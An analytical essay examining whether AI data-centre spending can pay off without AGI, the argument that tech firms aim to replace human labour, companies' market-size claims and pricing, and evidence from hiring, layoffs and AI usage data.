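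So far, usage seems to be growing faster than prices are falling. The amount of text that models processed through Amazon's Bedrock grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. That figure covers all customers, while the sevenfold rise in spending covers only the Fortune 500, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that prices are falling and sales are rising. OpenAI told investors that usage rose after it cut the prices of its cheaper models, which is encouraging, though usage could rise without bringing in more money.

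Meta's new personal agent, Muse, is a harder case. Li said in October that Meta expected each dollar of computing to do more than ten times as much work within a year, but the total cost of serving users to rise anyway, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). Meta must therefore expect the amount of work to grow more than tenfold. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used Muse in its first six weeks, and Zuckerberg wants it to stay free for most of them. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that he plans to charge businesses for transactions, heavy users for subscriptions, and companies for tools to use at work. Meta has barely begun to sell these products, so the income from them is less certain than the costs.

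### Which spending needs AGI

Together, the data centres of 2025 and 2026 need to bring in about $517 billion a year in sales, roughly two and a half times what customers pay for AI now. Reaching that by the deadline of about 2028 requires growth of around 60% a year, which is demanding but slower than Google Cloud's current growth. Ordinary cloud services and advertising will also use some of the capacity. Models like today's could bring in that much if more companies adopted them, so justifying this spending requires continued growth but doesn't require AGI.

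The 2027 plans are riskier. Adding them raises the required sales to nearly $1 trillion a year by roughly 2029, about five times present sales. Programmers have been among the most eager buyers of AI, but they couldn't supply that much revenue alone, so AI companies would have to sell just as successfully to accountants, hospitals, insurers and many others. Systems well short of AGI might sell that well, but they would have to be reliable enough to reduce the checking that Storm describes.

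The $2.4 trillion or more required by 2030 is about twelve times present sales, so sales would have to grow by more than 85% a year for four years. It is hard to see how they could unless AI were doing a large share of paid work, and such AI would at least come close to meeting OpenAI's old definition of AGI. But most of the $7 trillion is still a projection. The companies can cancel much of what they haven't ordered, as Li's plan for Meta allows, so the amount that depends on AGI today is far smaller than $7 trillion.

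Research depends on it more directly. Alphabet's central costs, which it said were mainly for AI research and development, produced an operating loss of $7.66 billion between July and September. A company can keep serving customers with the models it already has, so training a better one pays only if it wins new business or stops customers from leaving. Li told investors that Meta's reach would let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier, and that frontier models would open up new markets. By her account, much of Meta's capacity would be worth having even if the company were not racing to build superintelligence.

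If AI sales stopped growing at $200 billion a year, they would leave about $120 billion after running costs, while the data centres of 2025 and 2026 would lose about $188 billion of value a year. The five companies would be roughly $68 billion short every year before earning any return. The group could survive that, since Amazon alone made an operating profit of $28.1 billion last quarter, but the five companies' shareholders would have paid for many computers that never earned back their cost.

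## The argument that the aim is to replace labour

The data centres that technology companies plan to build by 2030 can pay for themselves only if AI earns many times what it earns now. Some critics think wages are the only source of money that large, and conclude that the companies want AGI so that they can sell a substitute for workers. In steps, the argument is:

1. The spending on AI will pay off only if it brings in very large revenue.
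2. The only pool of money large enough to supply that revenue is what employers pay for work.
3. Employers will pay AI companies on that scale only if they can cut their wage bills.
4. So the companies' aim is to replace labour.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks and left Google in 2023. On 31 October 2025, he told Bloomberg's *Wall Street Week* that the big companies were "betting on it causing massive job replacement by AI", because that was where the big money would be (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). When the interviewer asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said he believed they couldn't: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor".

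Hinton has also made a weaker claim. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, he called selling cheap substitutes for workers "one of the main sources of money" for the data centres, according to Fortune (2025). If it is only one of several, a company might recover its costs from the others, such as the chatbot fees he mentioned to Bloomberg.

Fortune (2025) reported that he told the Financial Times that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", and that he blamed the capitalist system rather than the technology. On this account, the search for profit is enough to produce mass unemployment, whether or not executives want people to be out of work.

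*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions, makes the political case. It uses the term "artificial labor" for AI and machines that do paid work, and collects examples from companies' own sales material. Artisan, a start-up, told employers to "stop hiring humans". Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, listed "no workers compensation" among their advantages and said it could cut customers' driver costs by 24% to 40%. Salesforce, a large software company, advertised "digital labor".

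This is good evidence about what those companies sell. But the staff named six companies to support their statement that AI companies acknowledge a goal of paying workers less, and none is a hyperscaler, OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. Their evidence about the large technology companies is weaker. For Meta, they quoted Zuckerberg's remark that its AI systems had begun improving themselves, which doesn't mention work. Their summary also quoted the insurer UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, which appears later, ends "to the best resource", so the AI would choose where to send the calls and not necessarily answer them.

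Mechanize, a start-up that three AI researchers founded in 2025, embraces the goal that the critics describe. It wants to automate all work, and it makes simulated workplaces where AI models can practise office tasks. The Senate staff quote its website, where the company calls the market "absurdly large" and points to workers' total income, which it put at about $60 trillion a year worldwide. Its founders argue that full automation would make goods and services so plentiful that people would be better off even if their wages fell, because they could live on investments and government payments. Most people own few investments, so the argument relies heavily on government payments. Mechanize shows that some people in the industry sincerely want to replace all labour, but it is a small company and doesn't represent Microsoft or Google.

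### What the market figures measure

Critics often start with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by its performance at "economically valuable work". A machine can outperform people without replacing them. Chess programs have beaten every human player for about twenty years, yet grandmasters still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play. But few customers would pay extra for a person to calculate a payroll, so many employers could use a system that met OpenAI's definition as a substitute for workers.

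The market figures in the companies' prospectuses seem to offer stronger evidence that the aim is to replace labour. Mint notes that Anthropic never explicitly called its $40 trillion figure for knowledge work a total addressable market. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, which appeared before the public filing, described the approach to sizing the market as counting human labour instead of software spending. According to Fortune (2026), the reasoning is that older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them outright, whereas AI developers argue that their models can increasingly do a task from start to finish.

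Xataka's *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones* treats the $40 trillion business that Anthropic promises investors as roughly the sum of knowledge workers' pay. The columnist contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft, which sold Excel to accountants for a fraction of the value they produced with it, while the accountants kept their jobs and salaries. On this reading, Anthropic would sell a replacement for the accountant, so its market is the accountant's entire salary.

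But Anthropic wrote of "economic value", which could mean pay or output. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint, and workers receive a little over half of that, or about $62 trillion, by the International Labour Organization's estimates. If the $40 trillion is pay, knowledge workers receive nearly two thirds of the world's pay. That is possible, since they include most of the best-paid people, but it seems high. If the figure is output and they receive the usual share, their pay is about $21 trillion. Anthropic's wording fits output better, because the company said its near-term opportunity was to "expand this value", and few employers would want to spend more on wages.

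SpaceX calculated its $28.5 trillion total addressable market differently. The total is slightly less than the output of the United States, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) points out, and $26.5 trillion of it is AI. By far the largest part of the AI figure is $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications" (Fortune, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, traced that part to an estimate of the whole digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The estimate covers all economic activity that relies on digital technology or gains a lot from it, including online shopping, card payments, telephone networks and Netflix subscriptions. Forecasts for business software alone, which the term "enterprise applications" might suggest, are about $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030.

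Cape Fear Advisors give $22.7 trillion as the organisation's own figure, but IT News Africa's *Digital Economy Expected to Grow 9.5% within the Global Economy* (2025) reported it as $28 trillion for 2026, based on the outlook of more than 400 survey respondents. SpaceX left out China and Russia, which together produce a little under a fifth of world output. Subtracting a fifth from $28 trillion leaves about $22.4 trillion, so the exclusion probably explains the difference.

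The table shows how the companies, or the forecasters they cite, appear to have reached the main figures. Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the methods for SpaceX, except for the exclusion of China and Russia.

| Figure | How it was built | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: knowledge work, $40 trillion | Value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025 | Output or pay; the wording allows either |
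| SpaceX: enterprise applications, $22.7 trillion | Size of the digital economy, without China and Russia | Output |
| SpaceX: AI infrastructure, $2.4 trillion | Forecast data-centre capacity, multiplied by the 2025 rent for an AI chip | Possible sales of computing power |
| SpaceX: consumer subscriptions, $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people aged ten or over, each paying nearly $12 a month | Possible sales |
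| SpaceX: digital advertising, $600 billion | World spending on digital advertising in 2025 | Actual sales, mostly by Google and Meta |
| IDC forecast cited by Anthropic, $22.5 trillion | Total effect of AI on the world economy up to 2031 | Economic effect over several years |

None of SpaceX's figures measures wages, so its $28.5 trillion is poor evidence that it wants to replace workers. Much better evidence appears elsewhere in the filing, an amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), where SpaceX told investors that the true value of AGI lies in the ability to create "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". An employer that could rent a copy of a competent engineer would have less reason to hire one. But the copies could also do work that nobody does today, and in the filing's preceding sentence SpaceX describes AGI as "profoundly augmenting human productivity". SpaceX was also explaining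 why investors should value its data centres, which would have to run the copies.

Even if a company's market estimate consisted entirely of wages, it would be weak evidence that the company plans to take those wages. Companies have long included much more in their market estimates than they could hope to sell. In 2019, Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by including every mile that people travelled in their own cars or on public transport, and most people still drive themselves. Hindustan Times explains that Airbnb and Uber measured all spending on the activity they served, and that Anthropic extended the method to work. Anthropic's figure shows where it thinks AI could be useful and how large it wants investors to think the opportunity is.

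### Whether the money has to come from wages

The revenue the companies need depends on how much they build. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, they need sales of about $340 billion a year to cover the data centres of 2026, and would need at most about $3 trillion a year by 2030 if they spend at the rate S&P projects. These amounts are 0.85% and 7.5% of knowledge workers' pay if that pay is $40 trillion a year, or 1.6% and 14% if it is $21 trillion.

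Those percentages understate the amount of work at stake, because an employer won't replace a clerk with an AI system that costs as much as the clerk. Suppose employers pay AI companies half of what they save on wages. For AI companies to bring in $340 billion, employers must cut their wage bills by $680 billion. At an average cost of $40,000 a worker, that is 17 million jobs. For AI companies to bring in $3 trillion, employers must cut $6 trillion, or 150 million jobs. If AI is "much cheaper" than workers, as Hinton expects, it must replace even more of them to bring in the same revenue. At a quarter of the wage, $3 trillion of AI sales would require replacing 300 million workers.

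But AI companies could also take a share of new output. If AI helped knowledge workers produce more and employers paid AI companies half the gain, the value of output would have to rise by as much as wages would otherwise have to fall, because half of either amount must equal the revenue they need.

| Source of the money | To supply $340 billion a year | To supply $3 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
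| Replaced wages, with half the saving going to AI companies | Cuts worth 1.7% of $40 trillion | Cuts worth 15% |
| Extra output, with half the gain going to AI companies | Knowledge workers produce 1.7% more | They produce 15% more |
| Digital advertising and business software, worth $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion together | 17% to 20% of the whole market | More than the whole market |

A 1.7% gain in output is modest. A 15% gain would add $6 trillion on top of the growth that would have happened anyway, equal to nearly two years of ordinary growth for the world economy. That is a lot to expect by 2030, but the forecast that 150 million workers will be replaced by then is also ambitious.

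Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thinks existing markets will justify much of the spending on AI. He told the Guardian that people don't have to believe in AGI to think generative AI is important, because it will change advertising, search, software and social networks. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, Milmo quotes him comparing spending on AI with the $600 billion a year that goes into oil and gas extraction. The five hyperscalers alone plan to spend more than that in 2026. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital disagrees, saying in the same article that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade.

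Evans and Cahn could both be right, since Evans is describing what the companies do now and Cahn what they propose to do. The claim that only wages are large enough is false for this year's construction, but close to true for $3 trillion a year if "what employers pay for work" includes payments for extra work as well as replaced work. Advertising and software can't supply that much, so most of the money would have to come from employers in some form. This doesn't establish whether employers would have to dismiss anyone to afford it.

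### Whether employers would pay without cutting wages

Suppose an accountancy firm has ten accountants who cost $80,000 each and together bring in $1.2 million in fees. For $100,000 a year, it buys an AI system that saves a fifth of their time. The firm could dismiss two accountants and save $160,000, for a net gain of $60,000. Or it could keep all ten and serve 25% more clients, earning another $300,000 in fees, for a net gain of $200,000.

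Keeping everyone is more profitable than dismissing two accountants only if the firm can find more than about 13% more clients. One firm might take those clients from its competitors, but they can buy the same AI, and demand for tax returns is limited. If fees fall, some small businesses that now do their own accounts might hire an accountant. The claim that employers must cut wages to pay for AI is therefore strongest where lower prices would do little or nothing to increase demand for the work.

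Many employers will do some of each. The Senate staff quote JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, as expecting its operations team to shrink by about 10% over five years while the business grows by more than 25%. With the same amount of work per person, a team of 1,000 would have grown to 1,250, but instead it shrinks to 900. Of the 350 fewer people, 100 are cuts to the present team and 250 are jobs the bank never creates. A critic could fairly call all 350 replaced labour, although most of them would never appear in a count of layoffs.

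People who argue about replacement often fail to distinguish between replacing tasks, jobs and workers. AI replaces a task when it does something a person used to do, such as typing up a letter. It replaces a job when an employer no longer needs the position, and it replaces a worker when someone who held such a job can't find comparable work. Suppose a law firm has five secretaries and AI takes over 60% of their tasks. The firm might then need only two secretaries and cut three jobs. If two of the three who lose their positions retire and the other becomes a paralegal, AI has replaced 60% of the tasks, three jobs and no workers. If the firm instead uses the time saved to answer clients faster, it might keep all five secretaries.

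The Senate staff reached their most quoted number, 97 million American jobs lost within ten years, by moving quickly from which tasks could be automated to how many jobs would be lost. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate whether AI or machines could automate each of 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations within ten years fully, partly, with a person involved, or not at all. The staff gave core tasks twice the weight of minor ones, converted each occupation's score into a percentage of employees displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023.

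This method implies that 40% of home health aides would lose their jobs. A machine could perhaps do 40% of an aide's work, such as keeping records and reminding patients to take their pills, but the aide would still have to help the patient out of bed. If the patient lives alone, the aide can't use the time saved to care for someone else. The method also leaves out the price of the machines, any new demand and any new jobs. The staff acknowledged its limits and called the result "one potential future". The result is a rough estimate of how many tasks machines might one day do, and is not evidence of what AI companies are aiming for.

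### Why firms may prefer substitutes

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI which imitates people tends to replace them, while AI that does things people can't do tends to make their work more valuable. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thought AI that complements workers would create more wealth in the long run, but that researchers, businesses and governments all had too much incentive to favour AI that replaces them.

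To show why imitating human work is a limited ambition, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. Machines would have herded the sheep, made the clay pots and mended the carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things rather than from automating old ones.

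A business may still prefer AI that replaces workers, partly because replacement is easier to plan. An insurer that wants to automate claims handling knows what the work is, what good work looks like and what it costs. If it wants AI to help its staff invent a new kind of insurance, it has to guess what customers would buy and reorganise the company around the new product. Researchers similarly find it convenient to measure AI against people, since human performance gives them a ready-made target.

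The other incentives concern how the money is divided. Workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of the gains from a new tool, and a substitute weakens their position even if the employer never buys it. Taxes also favour replacing workers, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. An American employer pays about $86,100, including payroll tax, for a clerk on a salary of $80,000. An AI system that did the same job for $84,000 would be cheaper for the employer, even though the clerk's labour costs less before tax.

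Brynjolfsson argues that companies could drift towards replacing labour just because systems that do so are easier to design and sell than the alternatives and are taxed more favourably. His argument is harder to refute than Hinton's because it does not depend on wages being the only pool of money large enough to repay the investment in AI. It is also less of an accusation, because the incentives he describes affect people who have no particular wish to replace anyone.

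Whether an AI system replaces workers or complements them depends as much on how people use it as on the system itself. A freelance translator who pays for an AI subscription does more work and keeps the extra income. A publisher might buy the same subscription to replace its freelance translators. Both pay the AI company, so it has little reason to build a product that suits only one of them.

### An intended result and a foreseen one

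Even if all three premises were true, the argument would need another step to show that replacement is the aim, because a company can expect a result without aiming at it. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but pain isn't the purpose. One way to test whether a result is an aim is to ask whether the plan would have failed without it. The dentist's plan would still succeed if the patient felt no pain.

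If AI became enormously profitable but people went on doing most of the work, Mechanize would have failed, and so would Macrohard, SpaceX's plan for a software company operated entirely by AI. Amazon's cloud business would not have failed, because Amazon would earn just as much if its customers paid for AI out of higher sales and kept all their staff. Anthropic and OpenAI could also succeed that way with their present products.

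Hinton's word "betting" describes a position between the two. Someone who bets on a horse needs it to win, even if they don't care about the horse. If executives believed that AI could repay its cost only through wage cuts, they would be relying on those cuts as a means to profit and would have a reason to encourage them. The conclusion therefore depends both on whether wages are the only source large enough to repay that cost and on whether the executives believe they are.

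Whether a company aims to replace labour or does so only as a side effect makes little difference to a clerk who has lost her job, but it helps predict what the company would do if it found an equally profitable product that spared jobs. A company for which replacement is only a side effect would have no reason to turn the product down, while Mechanize would consider it a distraction.

### How the companies reply

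Meta has rejected the goal of replacing labour most openly. In his letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg presented Meta's plan as an alternative to automating all valuable work. Meta's income is better evidence for his position than the letter, because nearly all of it comes from advertising and Meta can therefore profit from better AI without any employer cutting its wage bill. But Zuckerberg also plans to sell companies AI tools for work, and those companies will decide how many workers they still need.

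Anthropic told investors that its "near-term" opportunity was to make knowledge workers' work more valuable, which leaves room for a different one later. In September it published three scenarios for what might follow (Nolan, 2026). In the mildest, AI is a helpful assistant with roughly the economic effect of the internet. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. Knowledge workers' wages stall while everyone else gains. In the most extreme, AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work.

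In the middle scenario, a company could earn a great deal by automating people's tasks without causing mass unemployment. Knowledge workers would still lose out, because AI would do much of the work they used to be paid for and they would benefit little from the growth. This might count as replacing labour if replacement is judged by who receives the money, though it would not if replacement means unemployment.

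Dario Amodei has been much less reassuring. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The Senate staff cited this as evidence of coming job losses, and critics often treat it as close to an admission that the aim is to replace labour.

Warning the public about job losses would be a strange way for a company to admit that it aims to replace workers, because a company that wanted to do so quietly would avoid alarming voters and regulators. Amodei told Big Technology that he had become more outspoken because AI systems were getting more powerful and he wanted "to make the point clearer". But such warnings can also attract customers, since an employer who hears that AI can do a junior analyst's job might well buy it. When Amodei repeated his forecast in an essay in early 2026,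 ION Analytics called it "a terrific sales pitch" for a company about to sell shares. Over the following month, shares in software companies and then professional-services firms fell as investors wondered whether Anthropic's tools could replace those firms' staff.

Anthropic's warning about widespread job losses is poor evidence about its aim, because both a worried company and an ambitious one could have reasons to give it. But the company can't later claim that the losses took it by surprise.

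Amodei also suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue from AI models to the government, which could redistribute it. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would cost the company about $2 billion a year. Its rivals would pay too, so the sacrifice is smaller than it looks. Even a company that wanted to replace workers might support such a tax to make the change easier for voters to accept. The proposal is therefore better evidence that Amodei believes his forecast than that Anthropic is trying to prevent it.

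## What hiring, layoffs and AI use show about replacing labour

If AI companies mainly want to sell a substitute for paid work, we should see four things. The companies should base their prices on wages rather than on the price of other software. People should be moving from asking AI for help to giving it whole tasks. Employers who buy AI should have fewer staff than they would without it. AI companies should also need fewer people themselves, since they get the newest models first.

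A technology company's prices are the closest thing to a test of its intent, because it sets them itself. It has much less control over whom its customers hire or lay off, so evidence about jobs mostly shows whether AI can replace workers and whether employers want it to.

### How companies price AI

Companies usually pay for business software by the "seat", a monthly fee for each employee who uses it. If a call centre pays $100 a month for each of its 100 agents and AI lets it manage with 60, the software seller's income falls from $10,000 a month to $6,000. A seller that charges for completed work doesn't lose income when a customer needs fewer employees.

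Some sellers of customer-service AI now charge by the enquiry or conversation. Intercom charges 99 cents for each enquiry that its AI agent resolves, and Salesforce launched its agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation. A person who costs $25 an hour and handles five customers an hour costs $5 a conversation, so a buyer can easily compare the AI's price with a wage.

In March 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was considering charging $2,000 a month for agents for well-paid knowledge workers and $20,000 a month for agents for PhD-level research. The higher price, $240,000 a year, is reasonable compared with a researcher's salary but not with an ordinary software subscription. But a reported plan is weaker evidence than a price list, and OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly charge subscriptions or a small fee per token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

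Token use follows wages only loosely. Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to occupations in the June edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many. Charging by the token would therefore be a poor way for a company to collect a fixed share of wages.

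The tools that customers build with those tokens mostly save staff time, which fits the labour-replacement reading better. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by the company's economists at 58 American businesses that use Claude. Interviewees described 100 internal tools in detail, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Of these, 80 automated tasks that people had done by hand, and 20 replaced software that the business had bought.

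### From helping to doing

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to sort users' anonymised conversations with it into two groups. In augmentation, the user learns something, asks for feedback or works through a task with Claude. In automation, the user hands the task over with little further input. In January, Anthropic (2026) published figures on both groups for its chat site, Claude.ai.

| Month | Automation | Augmentation |
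|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Automation grew over the year, but not steadily. In a sample of one million chats from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again.

People who want to hand work over to Claude increasingly do it outside the chat site. Businesses can connect their own software directly to Claude, and in 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation. The share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but by then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the researchers label separately. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers count requests.

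The June 2026 edition contains no new overall split, but it compares the products. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and a single human prompt in Claude Code. For 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, Claude Code users left more decisions to the model, mostly because they delegated more of the same tasks.

OpenAI's data give less support to the idea of a shift towards handing work over to AI. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Requests for information or advice made up 49% of messages and were growing faster than requests to produce something, which made up 40%. But 56% of work messages were requests to produce something, and the study left out business accounts,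 where handing over work is probably more common.

These categories classify conversations, so they don't show whether AI replaced paid work. A request to translate a document counts as automation even if the user would never have paid a translator. An hour that a shopkeeper spends improving a contract with Claude counts as augmentation, though a lawyer may have lost a fee.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests whether models can do professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and models have improved a great deal since.

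Each GDPval task comes with full instructions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work out what a confused client needs. OpenAI chose the occupations largely by the total wages earned in each, which suggests that it measures progress partly by how much paid work its models can do.

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. People were using Claude for about a third of them in early 2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

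### Anthropic's own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a workforce with unusually good access to AI. By August, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Juniors' share of new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in a company survey that they were hiring less because of AI.

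Yet Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so it had more technical staff and more juniors even though both shares fell. Technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Juniors fell from 21% of technical staff to 14%. If the company grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, its technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from about 128 to 235.

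Anthropic needs fewer people for a given amount of work, as the labour-replacement reading predicts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, though more code isn't necessarily better code, and reading what the agents produce has become a bottleneck. But Anthropic hasn't needed fewer people overall, because demand for its products has grown fast enough to outweigh the labour saved. An accountancy firm with a fixed number of clients couldn't count on such growth.

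Anthropic has also set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and is moving some employees into other roles. The researchers admit that these measures don't fix the fall in junior hiring, and they call for governments to provide retraining and income support. A company that sees replacing workers as a regrettable side effect might well act this way, but so might one that wants to avoid bad publicity before selling shares.

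### Cuts at the established companies

Amazon's warehouses are the clearest case of a company planning to use robots instead of hiring more workers. In October 2025 The New York Times described internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. This would save about 30 cents on each item Amazon picked, packed and delivered. Executives had told the board that robots could let the company sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view.

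This is good evidence of what Amazon wants as an employer, but much weaker evidence of why it develops general AI, because robots can move boxes without anything close to AGI.

It is harder to tell whether AI is replacing office staff. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI agents would mean fewer people in some jobs, more in others, and a smaller corporate workforce within a few years. Amazon then cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January 2026. The cuts were consistent with his prediction, but Jassy told analysts in October that neither money nor AI was really behind them, at least for now, and blamed the company's culture and its many layers of management.

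Critics suspect that companies also cut staff to pay for data centres. If each of the 30,000 jobs Amazon cut cost $250,000 a year, the cuts save $7.5 billion a year. That is only about 3% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, but 18% of the $42.4 billion by which its spending exceeded its cash from operations. Job cuts can't pay for the data centres, but they can noticeably reduce how much a company has to borrow.

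Meta came close to saying that it was cutting jobs to save cash when it told staff in April 2026 that it would lay off about a tenth of them, roughly 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments. Oracle, which is shortest of cash, reportedly laid off up to 30,000 people that month (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning*, 2026). But a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft has no shortfall and still cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025 and offered staff buyouts in 2026. Microsoft does, however, also want to protect its profits as depreciation rises.

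Either way, the company spends less on wages and more on chips. If AI has taken over a team's tasks, the company can manage without the team indefinitely. If the company only needed the cash, the remaining staff must work harder or some of the work must stop, and the company may later have to hire again. An outsider could tell these cases apart by checking which roles the company cut and whether it refilled them, but companies rarely publish that.

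### What AI's customers do with their staff

The businesses in Anthropic's interviews rarely replaced workers outright. Only two had eliminated a role because of AI and dismissed the person in it. Five had pushed out people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired because of it, mostly to install and support it. But about two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. One interviewee described buying tokens instead of hiring, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026).

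Contractors fared worst. Nine businesses had cut them, including a financial company that dropped well over a hundred overseas data processors and developers. To outsource a task, a business has to describe it precisely, which also makes the task easier to hand to AI. Ending a contract usually doesn't require a layoff, so these losses are easy to miss in national statistics.

Anthropic picked the businesses for variety, and all of them were its customers, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalised to the whole economy. A much broader survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that didn't use it, and that 39% of the firms using AI had grown.

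Of the AI-using firms that made cuts, 9% said AI was an important reason and 24% said it was a minor one. So about 1% of all AI-using firms cut staff largely because of AI, and fewer than 4% did so even partly because of it. The survey is less informative about jobs that firms never created, because a firm that grew from 100 people to 105 counts as growing even if it would have reached 115 without AI.

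The investment bank Goldman Sachs told staff in October 2025 that it would limit hiring and cut some roles as it adopted AI, but it still expected to end the year with more employees than it started with, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman Sachs warns staff of more layoffs as AI saves costs* (2025).

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The bank's economists have also counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so by this measure AI accounts for around 0.3% of the total.

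The figure could be too low or too high. It counts announcements, so it leaves out hiring freezes and employees who leave and aren't replaced, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) explains. It also includes cuts that may never have happened and cuts that had little to do with AI.

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Companies have a motive to do this because investors would rather hear that a company is modernising than that it hired too many people or is selling less. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were doing it. He had a reason to play down AI's part in layoffs because OpenAI sells AI, but the monthly figures suggest he was right about at least some companies.

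Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. It counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The usefulness of AI models didn't fall and rise that sharply over those months. A few large announcements can change the total considerably, and so can a change in which explanation employers favour.

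It can be hard to tell from one company's layoffs whether AI is replacing labour. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut about 40% of its staff, going from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and its executives said AI tools let smaller teams do more. But Block had employed only about 3,800 people in 2019. The same layoffs could have happened because AI made a smaller company workable, or because Block had hired too many people during the pandemic and chose to correct the mistake when crediting AI would make it look good.

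Companies sometimes have an incentive to understate AI's role in job cuts instead. According to The New York Times, the Amazon documents discussed avoiding words such as "automation" and "AI" and using "advanced technology" instead. A company that worries about angry workers or local politicians may blame a reorganisation for cuts that AI made possible. Nobody knows whether employers overstate AI's role more than they understate it, so their explanations are a poor measure of its effect on jobs.

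### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can avoid relying on those explanations by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. The most influential study of this kind uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who warned that companies have too much incentive to build substitutes for workers, conducted it with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They grouped occupations by their exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work language models can do or already do.

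The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data up to June, found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 13%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

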